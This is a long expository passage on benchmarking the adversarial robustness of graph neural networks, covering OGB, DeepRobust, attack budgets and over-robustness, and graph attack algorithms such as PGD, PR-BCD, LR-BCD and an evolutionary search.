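OGB began with 15 datasets. Five are for predicting properties of nodes, six for missing links, and four for properties of whole graphs. The largest, ogbn-papers100M, has 111 million papers, about 41,000 times as many as Cora, and 1.6 billion citations. Each dataset comes with a fixed split and metric. The metric is accuracy for most node tasks, and for link prediction it usually depends on how highly the model ranks true links among false ones. All of these metrics are computed from predictions on the graphs as OGB supplies them.

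The leaderboard rules deal with the problems that Shchur, Errica and their colleagues had found. Open Graph Benchmark's *Rules for the Experimental Protocol* let researchers use the training labels however they like, the validation labels only for ordinary tuning of settings, and the test labels only for the final evaluation. (One dataset, on collaborations between authors, also allows training on the validation labels once the settings are final.) The *Leaderboards* page calls for the average and standard deviation of test performance over ten random seeds, along with validation performance, code, the number of parameters, the settings tried and the hardware. It does not call for results on an altered graph.

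OGB's entrants run the tests themselves and submit their scores and code, whereas RobustBench requires the trained model so that its maintainers can attack it. To run attacks themselves, OGB's organisers would have had to collect trained models or retrain every entry from its code.

OGB probably didn't measure robustness because its team had set out to provide large, realistic datasets and a fair way to compare accuracy on them. The team certainly knew about attacks, since Stephan Günnemann, a co-author of both Nettack and Metattack, was on OGB's steering committee.

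### Natural shift and deliberate attack

OGB does test one kind of robustness, since most of its splits make the test data differ from the training data in a way that would also occur in practice. In ogbn-products, the nodes are Amazon products and the edges join products that customers buy together. The model trains on the best-selling 8% and is tested on the least popular 90%, on the assumption that a company would label its important products first. Other datasets separate training from test data by publication date, species or molecular structure.

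Hu and colleagues measured the effect by testing the same kind of model on a random split with the same proportions. The scores below are accuracies, except for ogbn-proteins, which uses ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Dataset | Basis of OGB's split | Random split (%) | OGB's split (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products | sales rank | 88.20 | 78.50 | 9.70 |
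| ogbn-proteins | species | 87.83 | 77.68 | 10.15 |
| ogbn-arxiv | publication date | 73.54 | 71.74 | 1.80 |

A random split would have hidden a large weakness on two of the three datasets. But nobody chose the unpopular products in order to fool a particular model. They are the same for every entrant, and they were fixed before anyone had trained a model on the new split. An attacker, by contrast, looks for the change that does the most harm. For a graph $G$ with $n$ test nodes, the two quantities are:

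$$\text{OGB accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(G)_i = y_i\big] \qquad\quad \text{robust accuracy} = \min_{G' \in B(G)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(G')_i = y_i\big]$$

Here $B(G)$ is the set of all graphs within the attacker's budget, and this version assumes one attacker who alters the graph once for all test nodes. OGB evaluates a model on a single graph, no matter how much the test nodes differ from the training nodes. Robust accuracy depends on the worst graph in $B(G)$, and this set is usually enormous. If we ignore the direction of citations, ogbn-arxiv has about 14.3 billion pairs of papers, so an attacker who may add or remove one edge can choose from that many altered graphs.

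Neither kind of test can replace the other. A model might classify unpopular products very well and still get one wrong because of a single well-chosen edge. It could also do badly on next year's papers even if it resists every small change to the graph's edges.

### Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks

In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks*, Dwivedi, Joshi and colleagues (2020) tested which design ideas improve a GNN. A larger model may win because of its size alone, so they compared models with about 100,000 parameters each, and used 500,000 to test larger and deeper versions. They also limited training to 12 hours and ran each experiment with four random seeds.

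The benchmark by Dwivedi and colleagues had eight datasets, four of them artificial, and covered four types of task: predicting a number for a graph, classifying graphs, classifying nodes and predicting links. They considered a dataset appropriate if it could show statistically significant differences in performance between GNNs. Cora and Citeseer did not meet this standard. On the seven medium-sized datasets, GNNs that pass information between neighbours did better than newer designs that can, in theory, tell more graphs apart.

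Two of the datasets were MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are also used in research on image robustness. Dwivedi and colleagues turned each image into a graph whose nodes are superpixels, or small patches of similar pixels. So in 2020 CIFAR-10 was in both a graph benchmark and RobustBench, but only RobustBench tested models against attacks.

### How equal clean accuracy can hide unequal robustness

Two models can tie on either of these benchmarks and still differ greatly under attack. For example, the model from the invented citation graph earlier (model A) predicts "theory" if the average score is positive. Model B uses the median of the same scores instead.

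Suppose both models misclassify the same 20 of 100 test papers, so both have a clean accuracy of 80%. Of the other 80 papers, 40 are like paper P (scores of 1, 2 and 0 for itself and its neighbours) and 40 are like paper Q (21 scores of 1).

Now suppose an attacker targets each paper separately and can add one edge from it to a paper with a score of −5, the lowest in the graph. As before, that edge makes model A misclassify P but not Q. Model B still classifies both correctly, because the median for P is 0.5 (the median of −5, 0, 1 and 2). Robust accuracy is therefore 40% for model A and 80% for model B.

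With two added edges, the median for P becomes 0, so it is no longer positive, and model B's robust accuracy also falls to 40%. Clean accuracy would not have shown that the models differ at one added edge or that they tie at two.

Real models can behave in the same way. On a citation graph with about 660,000 papers, Zheng and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 68.02% for an ordinary GAT and 67.93% for a GAT with adversarial training. Under TDGIA, an attack that injects new nodes, the ordinary GAT's accuracy fell to 56.63% on average, while the adversarially trained GAT's stayed at 67.69%. A leaderboard for clean accuracy would have ranked the less robust model first by 0.09 percentage points.

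### What DeepRobust supplied

Researchers did have shared code for testing robustness. *DeepRobust* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library with attacks and defenses for images and graphs. The graph part contained nine attacks, including Nettack and Metattack, and four defenses. It supported one type of model, the GCN, and five small datasets, and it included copies of graphs that had already been attacked.

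This saved people from rebuilding each method from its paper. But the manual set no common rules for using the code. Users chose their own dataset, attack and budget, and they had no ranking to submit results to. One researcher could report a defense's accuracy after Metattack had changed 5% of the edges, and another could report a different defense's accuracy at 25%. Both would have used the library correctly, but nobody could tell from the two numbers which defense was better.

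One of the manual's examples tests GCN-Jaccard, a defense that deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, on a copy of Cora that Metattack had altered in advance. Metattack computes its changes on a surrogate GCN without this filter, so the example is a transfer attack. It demonstrates the code well, but a good score on it would be weak evidence that the defense can withstand an adaptive attack.

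Zheng and colleagues call DeepRobust a toolkit and say it was never designed as a benchmark. *Trustworthy AI*, a survey from the same year (2021), similarly describes DeepRobust as a library and RobustBench as an evaluation platform. The 2021 claim therefore holds for the two main graph benchmarks and the main library.

### How far behind was graph learning?

The image leaderboard dates from October 2020, and the graph one followed 13 months later, in November 2021. That gap is short given that Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for images in 2013 and Nettack, an early graph attack, appeared in 2018. Image research took about seven years to get from early attacks to a public robustness leaderboard, and graph research took about three.

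Graph researchers were also still building their benchmarks for clean accuracy in 2020. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* came out in March and OGB in May, a few months before RobustBench. Image researchers could build on datasets that were already standard, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

General graph benchmarks have continued to focus on performance. *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) collects 38 datasets on subjects such as social networks, chip design and weather forecasting. Its abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes standard splits and metrics, a common method for tuning models, and tests on data that differ from the training data. The abstract, the benchmark's five design principles and the table comparing it with six others do not mention attacks. The table has a column for natural shift but none for adversarial robustness.

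One of GraphBench's tasks would suit an adversarial test well. It uses data from the social network Bluesky, with an edge from one user to another if the first has quoted, replied to or reposted the second. The model predicts how much engagement each user's future posts will receive, and Stoll and colleagues suggest using such predictions for ranking users and for influencer marketing. If they were used this way, users would have a reason to manipulate them, and could easily add edges by opening extra accounts to repost their own posts. GraphBench's split for this task tests only whether a model trained on earlier posts still works on later ones.

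## Which changes to a graph should count as small?

A robustness test counts a changed prediction under attack as an error, which is fair only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Image researchers rely on the budget to ensure this. If no pixel value moves by more than 8/255, or about 3% of its range, a picture of a frog still looks like a frog. Zheng and colleagues say norm limits became so common because they match human vision in this way.

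The size of a change in pixel values only roughly matches how noticeable the change is to a person. Moving a whole picture one pixel to the left changes many pixel values by a large amount, though a person would hardly see the difference. But people can check any proposed budget by looking at the altered pictures. They can see that a budget of 0.5 is too large, for example, because it lets an attacker produce a plain grey square.

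Researchers usually measure a change to a graph by counting the edges that the attacker adds or removes. By this count, adding one link to Cora, a citation graph with about 3.7 million pairs of papers, is a tiny change. But if a paper has only one link, adding another doubles its neighbourhood. Nobody can tell from a drawing of Cora's 5,429 citation links whether a paper still belongs to the same topic.

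A budget is supposed to keep the attack unnoticeable, so that the defender does not simply undo it, and to keep the correct answer the same. A person can check both at once by looking at a picture, but with a graph they are separate problems.

### Can a defender notice a poisoned graph?

Many papers on poisoning, including those on Nettack and Metattack, require the altered graph to be similar to the original. Zheng and colleagues argue that this requirement makes little sense, because a defender who has the original can train the model on it instead, and one who doesn't have it cannot compare the two graphs.

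The first half of this argument assumes that the original graph is still good enough to train on. Suppose a bank checked its transaction graph in January and retrains its fraud model in December. The January graph lacks eleven months of new customers and new kinds of fraud, so the bank would lose a lot by training on it alone. But the bank can still use it for comparison. If accounts used to gain two or three links a month and a group of them gained fifty in November, the bank has reason to inspect that group. To avoid inspection, an attacker has to keep the new graph similar to the old one.

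Even a defender with no earlier copy of a graph may know what similar graphs usually look like. Someone who has worked with other citation graphs knows roughly how many references a paper has, and that papers mostly cite their own field. Zheng and colleagues partly anticipate this, pointing out that a defender who notices an odd degree distribution (how many nodes have one link, two links and so on) would still struggle to find the malicious edges.

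That point is fair for statistics of the whole graph, but not for every kind of evidence. Zheng and colleagues themselves mention GNNGuard, a defense that needs only the altered graph and uses the dissimilarity between nodes' features to reduce the effect of an attack. So a defender without the original graph can sometimes act against particular edges, and an attacker has a reason to link nodes with similar features.

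The claim that comparison is impossible is therefore too strong. Zheng and colleagues' recommendation to judge unnoticeability from the defender's point of view rather than the attacker's is sounder. Partial knowledge is a good reason to follow it, though they do not measure how much such knowledge helps.

A budget can also reflect an attacker's resources. A fraudster may have money for only 20 fake transactions, regardless of whether the bank would notice more. Zheng and colleagues keep only basic limits of this kind in their benchmark, and expect attackers to adopt stricter ones as defenders learn to identify malicious nodes.

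### Preserving degrees or homophily

Some researchers have tried to improve on the edge count by also requiring the attacker to preserve some property of the graph. Nettack, for example, keeps the degree distribution close to the original. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can preserve the degree distribution exactly and still destroy the information in the graph.

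An attacker can replace two links, $i$–$j$ and $u$–$v$, with $i$–$v$ and $u$–$j$ without changing how many links any node has. If $i$ and $j$ are theory papers and $u$ and $v$ are papers on neural networks, this swap replaces two links within topics with two links between topics. By repeating it, the attacker can turn a graph with homophily, where linked nodes mostly share a class, into one with heterophily, where they mostly do not, while keeping the degree distribution the same.

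Degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others with a similar number of links, has the same weakness. If $i$ has as many links as $u$, and $j$ as many as $v$, the exchange doesn't change assortativity at all. In 2021, Jintang Li and colleagues proposed measuring how much attacks change it. According to Gosch and colleagues, all the attacks in that study were very effective but changed assortativity by at most a few percentage points.

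Homophily measures are more promising because they take the nodes' features into account. Yongqiang Chen and colleagues proposed one in 2022, which Gosch and colleagues describe as follows:

$$h_u = \cos\Big(\sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j\, d_u}}\, X_j,\; X_u\Big)$$

Here $X_u$ is the list of node $u$'s features, $d_u$ is its number of links, and $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. The cosine is 1 if the node's features are in the same proportions as the weighted sum of its neighbours' features, and it falls as the proportions diverge.

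Suppose paper P in the invented citation graph contains two theory words and one network word. One of its two neighbours contains three theory words and one network word, and the other contains one of each. If all the neighbours have the same number of links, their words add up to four theory words and two network words, the same proportions as in P, so $h$ is 1. The attacker then links P to the hostile paper, which has five network words and no theory words. The total becomes four theory words and seven network words, and $h$ drops to 0.83, which a defender who monitors $h$ might notice.

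Chen and colleagues were mainly concerned with injection attacks, where the attacker invents the features of the new nodes. The measure is useful there because injection produces a tail of homophily values that the original graph does not have, and a limit on the change in $h$ prevents this. But when the attacker only adds or removes edges between existing nodes, the distribution of $h$ barely changes, so it is unclear how a limit on it could help.

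An attacker could, for instance, link P to a paper on neural networks that contains two theory words and one network word. P would then have a neighbour from the other topic, but $h$ would still be 1.

### Limits for each node

A global budget that is small relative to the whole graph can be very large relative to a single node. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, where a 5% budget allows 798 edge changes and the average degree is 5.68. The attacker can therefore change about 140 times as many edges as the average node has.

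The figure of 798 is too high because it is 5% of 15,962, which counts every link twice, once from each end. Counting each link once gives 7,981 links and a limit of 399 changes, or about 70 times the average degree. That limit is still far too high to protect individual papers. Gosch and colleagues report that most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, so 399 changes would be enough to remove every link from nearly 200 of them.

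When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with global budgets, most of the nodes whose predictions changed had received more edge changes than they originally had edges. Studies of attacks on a single node, by contrast, rarely allow many more changes than the node has edges.

Gosch and colleagues therefore limit both the total number of changes and the number at each node:

$$\Delta = \Big\lfloor \epsilon \sum_{u \in T} \frac{d_u}{2} \Big\rfloor \qquad\qquad \Delta_u = \Big\lfloor \frac{d_u}{2} \Big\rfloor$$

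Here $T$ is the set of target nodes, $\epsilon$ is the budget as a share of their links, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the attacker targets a tenth of Cora-ML's papers and these have the average number of links, a 5% budget allows only 39 changes in total. The limit for each node is half its number of links, or a quarter on the much larger ogbn-arxiv graph.

A node that looks robust under a fixed limit on added edges can look vulnerable under a limit relative to its degree. If an attacker can add one edge per paper, P's prediction flips and Q's does not. If the attacker can add edges equal to half a paper's degree, P's limit is still one, because it has two neighbours, but Q's is ten. Five are enough to flip Q's prediction, so both papers are vulnerable under this limit.

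The rule also gives a node with one link a budget of zero, so an attacker can affect it only through its neighbours. This makes sense if the aim is to keep neighbourhoods recognisable, but it describes fraud poorly, because a fraudster who opens a new account can easily add links to it.

The choice of limit affects the results. The table shows the accuracy (%) of an ordinarily trained GCN under a global budget of 25%, with and without the additional limit for each node. The last column uses LR-BCD, an attack that Gosch and colleagues developed to respect both limits.

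| Dataset | No attack | Global limit only | Global and per-node limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 38.0 | 48.5 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 38.0 | 45.3 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 39.3 | 52.8 |

Part of the apparent weakness of these models thus came from letting the attacker concentrate many changes on a few nodes. The comparison is inexact because neither attack is certain to find the most harmful changes. For a GAT on Citeseer, accuracy was about 36% with only the global limit and 29% with both limits. Adding a limit cannot make the worst case worse, so the attack with only the global limit evidently missed some harmful changes.

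Budgets that are too large can also harm training. Gosch and colleagues adversarially trained a GNN on a small social network of karate club members. With only a global limit, the model learned to ignore the edges almost entirely, whereas with per-node limits it became robust and still used the edges. Ignoring the edges makes sense if an attacker can rewire whole neighbourhoods, but it removes the reason for using a GNN.

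### Synthetic graphs with a known best classifier

The limit of half a node's degree is a rule of thumb. To find out when a change alters the correct answer, researchers need to know the correct answer for every altered graph. In *Revisiting Robustness*, Gosch and colleagues solve this problem by generating their own graphs with a method called the contextual stochastic block model.

A coin flip assigns each node to one of two classes. The node's 21 features come from a bell curve centred on its class average. The recipe then links each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they do not. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, a node has on average 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 outside it, almost the same as in Cora.

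The main setting is $K$, the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations. At $K = 1$, the best possible classifier is right 68.4% of the time using the features alone and 91.7% using the links as well. At $K = 5$, the features alone give 99.3% accuracy, so the links can add little.

Since Gosch and colleagues chose all the probabilities, they can calculate which class is more likely for any node in any graph. A classifier that always picks the more likely class is called Bayes optimal, and no other classifier has a lower expected error. If the two classes are equally large, the evidence for class 1 over class 0 is:

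$$\log \frac{P(\text{class 1})}{P(\text{class 0})} = \text{evidence from features} + (n_1 - n_0)\,\log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of links to nodes in each class, $p$ is 0.63% and $q$ is 0.15%. The last logarithm is about 1.44, so each link to a node in a class adds 1.44 in favour of that class. The features add $K^2/2$ on average in favour of the node's own class.

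If a node has three links to its own class and one to the other, the links contribute 2 × 1.44 = 2.88. At $K = 1$, typical features add 0.5, for a total of 3.38. Each new link to the other class subtracts 1.44, so the third makes the total negative, and the other class becomes more likely. At $K = 3$, the features add 4.5, and it takes six new links to make the total negative.

Removing a link between two nodes of the same class has the same effect as adding one between nodes of different classes. Gosch and colleagues prove that an attacker who makes either kind of change to a node's links, in any order, alters the Bayes classifier's answer for that node in the fewest possible steps.

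With this classifier as a reference, they define a truly adversarial graph. Let $f$ be the model under test, $g$ the reference classifier, $G$ the clean graph and $G'$ an altered graph within the budget. The altered graph is adversarial for $f$ at node $v$ if it meets three conditions:

1. $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$: the model agrees with the reference on the clean graph.
2. $g(G')_v = g(G)_v$: the change has not altered the reference answer.
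3. $f(G')_v \neq g(G)_v$: the model now gives a different answer.

Ordinary tests take the second condition for granted. If it fails, a model that changes its prediction may be right to do so. A model that keeps its old prediction in that case is what Gosch and colleagues call over-robust. For a model that was right on the clean graph, there are four possible outcomes with two classes:

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
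|---|---|---|
| **Reference answer stays the same** | robust | adversarial example |
| **Reference answer changes** | over-robust | correct response to the change |

A conventional test puts both entries in the left column down as robustness and both in the right column as successful attacks.

### How often common budgets change the correct answer

Gosch and colleagues then added links from each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the reference answer changed. The table shows the percentage of nodes whose reference answer changed at several budgets.

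| Added links | $K = 0.5$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 3$ | $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| the node's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| the node's degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The last row matters most for the earlier literature, because Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 90% to 1% with a budget of degree plus two. On synthetic graphs with $K = 1$, the same budget can change the correct answer for almost every node. Some predictions counted as failures in such a test may therefore be reasonable responses to a very different neighbourhood.

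Gosch and colleagues describe these percentages as lower bounds. They are percentages of nodes, not of the altered graphs that a budget permits. For a node in the 99.4%, the budget includes at least one graph in which the node's correct answer has changed, but it can also include graphs that meet all three conditions for a real adversarial example. Gosch and colleagues found both kinds within the same budgets.

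### Measuring over-robustness

To measure how much of a model's robustness is excessive, Gosch and colleagues count the edge changes it withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree and average over the test nodes. They call this $R(f)$. They then count only the changes it withstands before the reference answer changes, which gives $R(f,g)$. The over-robust share is:

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

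If a model keeps the same prediction through four changes at a node with four links, but the correct answer changes at the fourth, only the first three count as useful robustness. $R(f)$, which counts all four changes, is 1, and $R(f,g)$, which counts only the first three, is 0.75. The over-robust share is therefore 25%.

For a GCN at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to each node's degree, the share was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack. This attack links the target to the nodes in the other class whose features are most similar to its own, like the misleading paper with theory words in the earlier example. A model that ignores the links had a share of 35.6%, so the GCN was not far from the maximum.

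Stronger attacks gave much lower shares, because they usually changed the GCN's prediction before the correct answer had changed. The share fell to 11.4% under Nettack and to 7.6% under GR-BCD, a gradient-based attack on the model itself. Gosch and colleagues also ran Nettack on synthetic graphs of another type, in which a few nodes have very many links, and found that requiring the attack to preserve the degree distribution made almost no difference to over-robustness.

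The strength of the attack can also affect which model appears most robust. Label propagation, a simple method that spreads known labels along the links, looked the least robust under DICE, a weak attack that here linked the target to random nodes of the other class. After correction for changes in the correct answer, label propagation was the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5. With strong attacks, the conventional and corrected rankings largely agreed, which is reassuring only for benchmarks that use such attacks.

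Adding label propagation to the GCN's output reduced over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% and raised clean accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%, compared with 90.3% for the Bayes classifier. These figures suggest that much of the problem was missing information. When making a prediction, the Bayes classifier uses the labels of the training nodes around the target, but an ordinary GCN uses only their features and links.

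Gosch and colleagues also prove that a model classifying a newly added node can be robust in their sense without losing accuracy. This is because the Bayes classifier has the best possible accuracy, and if it is also the reference, its predictions always match the reference's on an altered graph. The theorem does not guarantee that an actual GNN can learn this classifier.

The reverse does not hold, since a useless model can still be perfectly robust in this sense. A model that always gives the opposite of the Bayes classifier's answer has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because it never meets the first condition. Readers therefore need to consider robustness scores together with clean accuracy.

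### From synthetic graphs to real ones

Nobody knows the best possible classifier for a real graph, so Gosch and colleagues could look only for indirect signs of over-robustness. On Cora-ML, they linked each test paper to more and more papers from one other class until a GCN changed its prediction. For papers that started with a single link, the prediction held through a median of more than ten additions. On the synthetic graphs, adding as many links as a node already had changed the correct answer for 55.4% of nodes at $K = 1$ and 21.9% at $K = 3$.

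They conjecture that the most resistant predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust. This is plausible, but whether it is true depends on how much the features reveal about a paper's topic. Cora-ML describes each paper with 2,879 features, and nobody knows which value of $K$ would correspond to them. If a paper's words almost determine its topic, as the features do at $K = 5$, then a model is right to keep its prediction after ten misleading citations are added.

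Label propagation doesn't resolve this question. When Gosch and colleagues added it to the GCN on Cora-ML, accuracy stayed about the same (86.7%, compared with 87.1%), but the model withstood fewer changes. They interpret this as a reduction in over-robustness, but without a reference classifier, it could equally be a loss of useful robustness.

The synthetic graphs also have only two classes, while Cora-ML has seven, and they lack the few very highly connected nodes that many real networks contain. Their absence seems less important, since over-robustness was similar on the other type of synthetic graph, which has them. Most nodes in both Cora and the synthetic graphs have only a few links, so a small budget is enough to replace much of a node's neighbourhood.

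A more basic difficulty is defining what it means for the correct answer to change. The synthetic recipe assigns each node a random class before adding any links. If an attacker later adds false links, that class stays the same, but the links can change which class looks most likely to someone who assumes they are real.

This distinction is decisive for some applications, such as fraud detection. A fraudster who sends small payments to twenty honest shops is still a fraudster, and a model that keeps flagging the account is correct, even if the reference classifier would now classify it as honest. But if a criminal takes over an honest user's account and starts dealing with other criminals, the new links reflect a real change, and a model that still classifies the account as honest is harmfully over-robust. Both cases could involve the same number of new links, so no limit on that number can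 separate them.

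## Why is the worst change to a graph hard to find?

Image researchers can test a new defense with AutoAttack, but no attack on graphs is as widely accepted. One reason is that edges, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts, so the attacker has to choose which pairs of nodes to "flip", adding an edge if there is none and removing it if there is one. The number of possible sets of flips grows extremely fast with the size of the graph.

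A graph of ten nodes has 45 pairs. There are 14,190 ways to flip three of them and about 1.2 million ways to flip five, so a computer can try them all. Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and therefore about 3.9 million pairs, and there are nearly 8 trillion ways to flip two of them. For the 399 changes that a 5% budget allows, the number of combinations has more than 1,700 digits.

### Greedy attacks

The simplest shortcut is a greedy attack, which chooses the changes one at a time. The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) computes the gradient once and flips the pairs where it indicates the most damage, while Nettack and Metattack recalculate after each flip. Even an attack that tried every pair in Cora-ML before each of 399 flips would need only about 1.6 billion trials. Mujkanovic and colleagues also note that a greedy attack with a large budget provides the attack for every smaller budget. Ngo and colleagues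 still included both Nettack and FGA in their 2026 benchmark.

Greedy attacks can miss changes that do damage only in combination. Take the classifier from the earlier example that uses the median score, and suppose a theory paper and its two neighbours all have a score of 1. If the attacker links the paper to two others with scores of −5, the median is still 1. A third such link lowers the median to −2 and flips the prediction. A greedy attack that compares single edges would not favour the first link, because that link doesn't change the median by itself.

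### Gradients for fractional edges

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted PGD, the usual attack on images, by allowing edges to be partly present during the search. Each pair of nodes gets a number $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. If the pair has no edge, 0.3 means adding one with a weight of 0.3. If it has an edge, 0.3 means reducing the weight to 0.7. A GCN can average over fractional edges, so the attack has a gradient to follow:

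$$p^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(p^{(t)} + \eta\,\nabla_p L\big(f(A \oplus p, X),\, y\big)\Big) \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le p_{ij} \le 1, \;\; \sum p_{ij} \le \Delta$$

Here $A \oplus p$ is the graph with the partial flips, $L$ is the error that the attacker wants to increase, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Delta$ is the budget. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the numbers within the budget. If their sum exceeds $\Delta$, it subtracts the same amount from each, then raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. With a budget of one edge, the numbers 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

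The attacker still has to turn these fractions into a real graph. Xu and colleagues treat each fraction as the probability of flipping that pair. They draw 20 random sets of flips and keep the most harmful set within the budget. With 5% of the edges changed, this method raised a GCN's error on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%, while a greedy attack raised it to 25.2%.

The best fractional graph for an attacker can be much more harmful than any real one. Suppose the attacker may add one edge, and two theory papers each have a score of 1 and two neighbours with scores of 1 and 0. Adding half an edge from each theory paper to a paper with a score of −5 makes both averages (2 − 2.5)/3.5, or about −0.14, so both predictions flip. A whole edge can flip only one of them. If the attacker draws each edge with a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the draws contain neither edge, half contain one, and a quarter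 contain both, which exceeds the budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues consider this relaxation gap one of the two main drawbacks of PGD on graphs, along with its poor scaling to large graphs.

### One budget for many nodes

When attacking an image classifier, an attacker has a separate budget for each image. In a global attack on a graph, all the nodes share one budget, so the attacker also has to decide which nodes to target. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) showed that cross-entropy, the usual loss, is poorly suited to global attacks.

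A node's cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Suppose there are two classes. Lowering $p$ from 0.10 to 0.01 increases the loss by 2.3, but the model had already misclassified the node, so the attacker gains nothing. Lowering $p$ from 0.55 to 0.45 flips a correct prediction but increases the loss by only 0.2. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can therefore waste much of its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies.

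Geisler and colleagues proposed the tanh margin instead:

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\Big)$$

Here $z_y$ is the raw score of the correct class and $z_c$ that of another class. The function is steepest when the correct class and its closest rival have equal scores. When the scores differ by 3, it is about a hundredth as steep, so the attack concentrates on predictions that are close to flipping. Another of their losses leaves out the nodes that are already misclassified. On PubMed, a greedy gradient attack reduced accuracy twice as much with this loss as with cross-entropy.

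With these losses, PGD was no longer clearly better than a greedy attack. At a 10% budget on Cora-ML, a GCN's accuracy was 64.1% after the greedy attack and 66.2% after PGD. But when Geisler and colleagues transferred the altered graphs to PPRGo, a GNN designed for very large graphs, its accuracy was lower on the graphs altered by PGD (70.4%) than on those altered by the greedy attack (72.4%).

A shared budget also rules out AutoAttack's way of combining attacks, which takes the worst result for each image separately. If two global attacks cause errors on a different two of four nodes, each has used the whole budget on its own version of the graph. The tester can count the errors from only one version, where the other two predictions are still correct. Targeted attacks don't have this problem because each node has its own budget.

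### Memory and random blocks

PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes, including pairs without an edge, because the attacker may add one. The ogbn-arxiv graph has 169,343 papers, so its full adjacency matrix has about 28.7 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take up about 115 GB, whereas a list of the existing citations takes up 23 MB.

The attack needs much more memory than the matrix. For PubMed, Geisler and colleagues put the matrix at 1.56 GB and the attack at around 20 GB. At the same ratio, attacking ogbn-arxiv would take about 1.5 TB, and they ran most of their experiments on graphics cards with 11 GB.

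Their solution, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a limited number of pairs at a time:

1. Choose a block of random pairs and set the number for each to 0.
2. Update these numbers using the gradient and bring them back within the budget.
3. Replace every pair whose number is still 0 with a new random pair. If more than half the numbers are above 0, replace the pairs with the lowest half instead.
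4. Repeat the second and third steps, then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the numbers that remain.
5. Draw random sets of flips, as in PGD, and keep the most harmful one within the budget.

The extra memory depends on the size of the block, not on the number of possible pairs. On ogbn-arxiv, training and attacking a model took less than two minutes in total. On ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million products, changing roughly 2% of the edges reduced accuracy below 60%, about the level of a model that ignores the edges.

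However, PR-BCD never examines most of the node pairs in a large graph. A block of 3 million is about 0.02% of the pairs in ogbn-arxiv. Even if the attack replaced the whole block in each of 500 rounds, it would cover only about a tenth of the pairs. Restricting the search to a block did no harm on small graphs, where PR-BCD was about as strong as full PGD. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, although running the attack for longer could partly make up for a small block.

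*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends the block method to poisoning, where the attack has to compute how each change would affect the trained model.

Gosch and colleagues developed LR-BCD, an attack that respects a limit at each node as well as the global one. It replaces PR-BCD's projection with a greedy one, because an exact projection with both kinds of limit is a notoriously hard problem. The greedy projection goes through the node pairs from the highest number to the lowest and accepts each if the global budget and the limits of both nodes allow it. Suppose paper P may gain only one edge, and the attack has assigned 0.9 and 0.8 to two edges at P and 0.3 to an edge elsewhere. LR-BCD accepts the first, skips the second and accepts the third. The greedy projection is fast, but it can miss a better combination.

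### Evolutionary search

*EvA* describes PR-BCD and LR-BCD as the best earlier gradient-based attacks. Its own attack uses a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's predictions. The search starts with 1,024 candidates, each a random list of node pairs to flip, as long as the budget allows. The algorithm applies each list to the graph, runs the model and gives better scores to the lists that leave the model less accurate.

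The algorithm makes new candidates by combining parts of good ones. With a budget of four, one parent might flip pairs 12, 57, 203 and 880, and another might flip pairs 5, 94, 641 and 702. Joining the first half of one list to the second half of the other gives 12, 57, 641 and 702. Each entry then has a 1% chance of being replaced with a new random pair. At least one node in the new pair must be a target that the model still classifies correctly, so the search doesn't waste changes on nodes the model already misclassifies. The process runs for 500 rounds.

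The table shows a GCN's accuracy (%) on Cora-ML after each attack, averaged over five data splits. The model's clean accuracy was 81.1%. The budget is a share of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, and the last two columns also apply the limit for each node.

| Budget | EvA | PR-BCD | EvA, per-node limits | LR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.8 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 78.5 |
| 2% | 69.0 | 73.2 | 69.8 | 75.9 |
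| 5% | 53.0 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| 10% | 42.0 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 64.4 |
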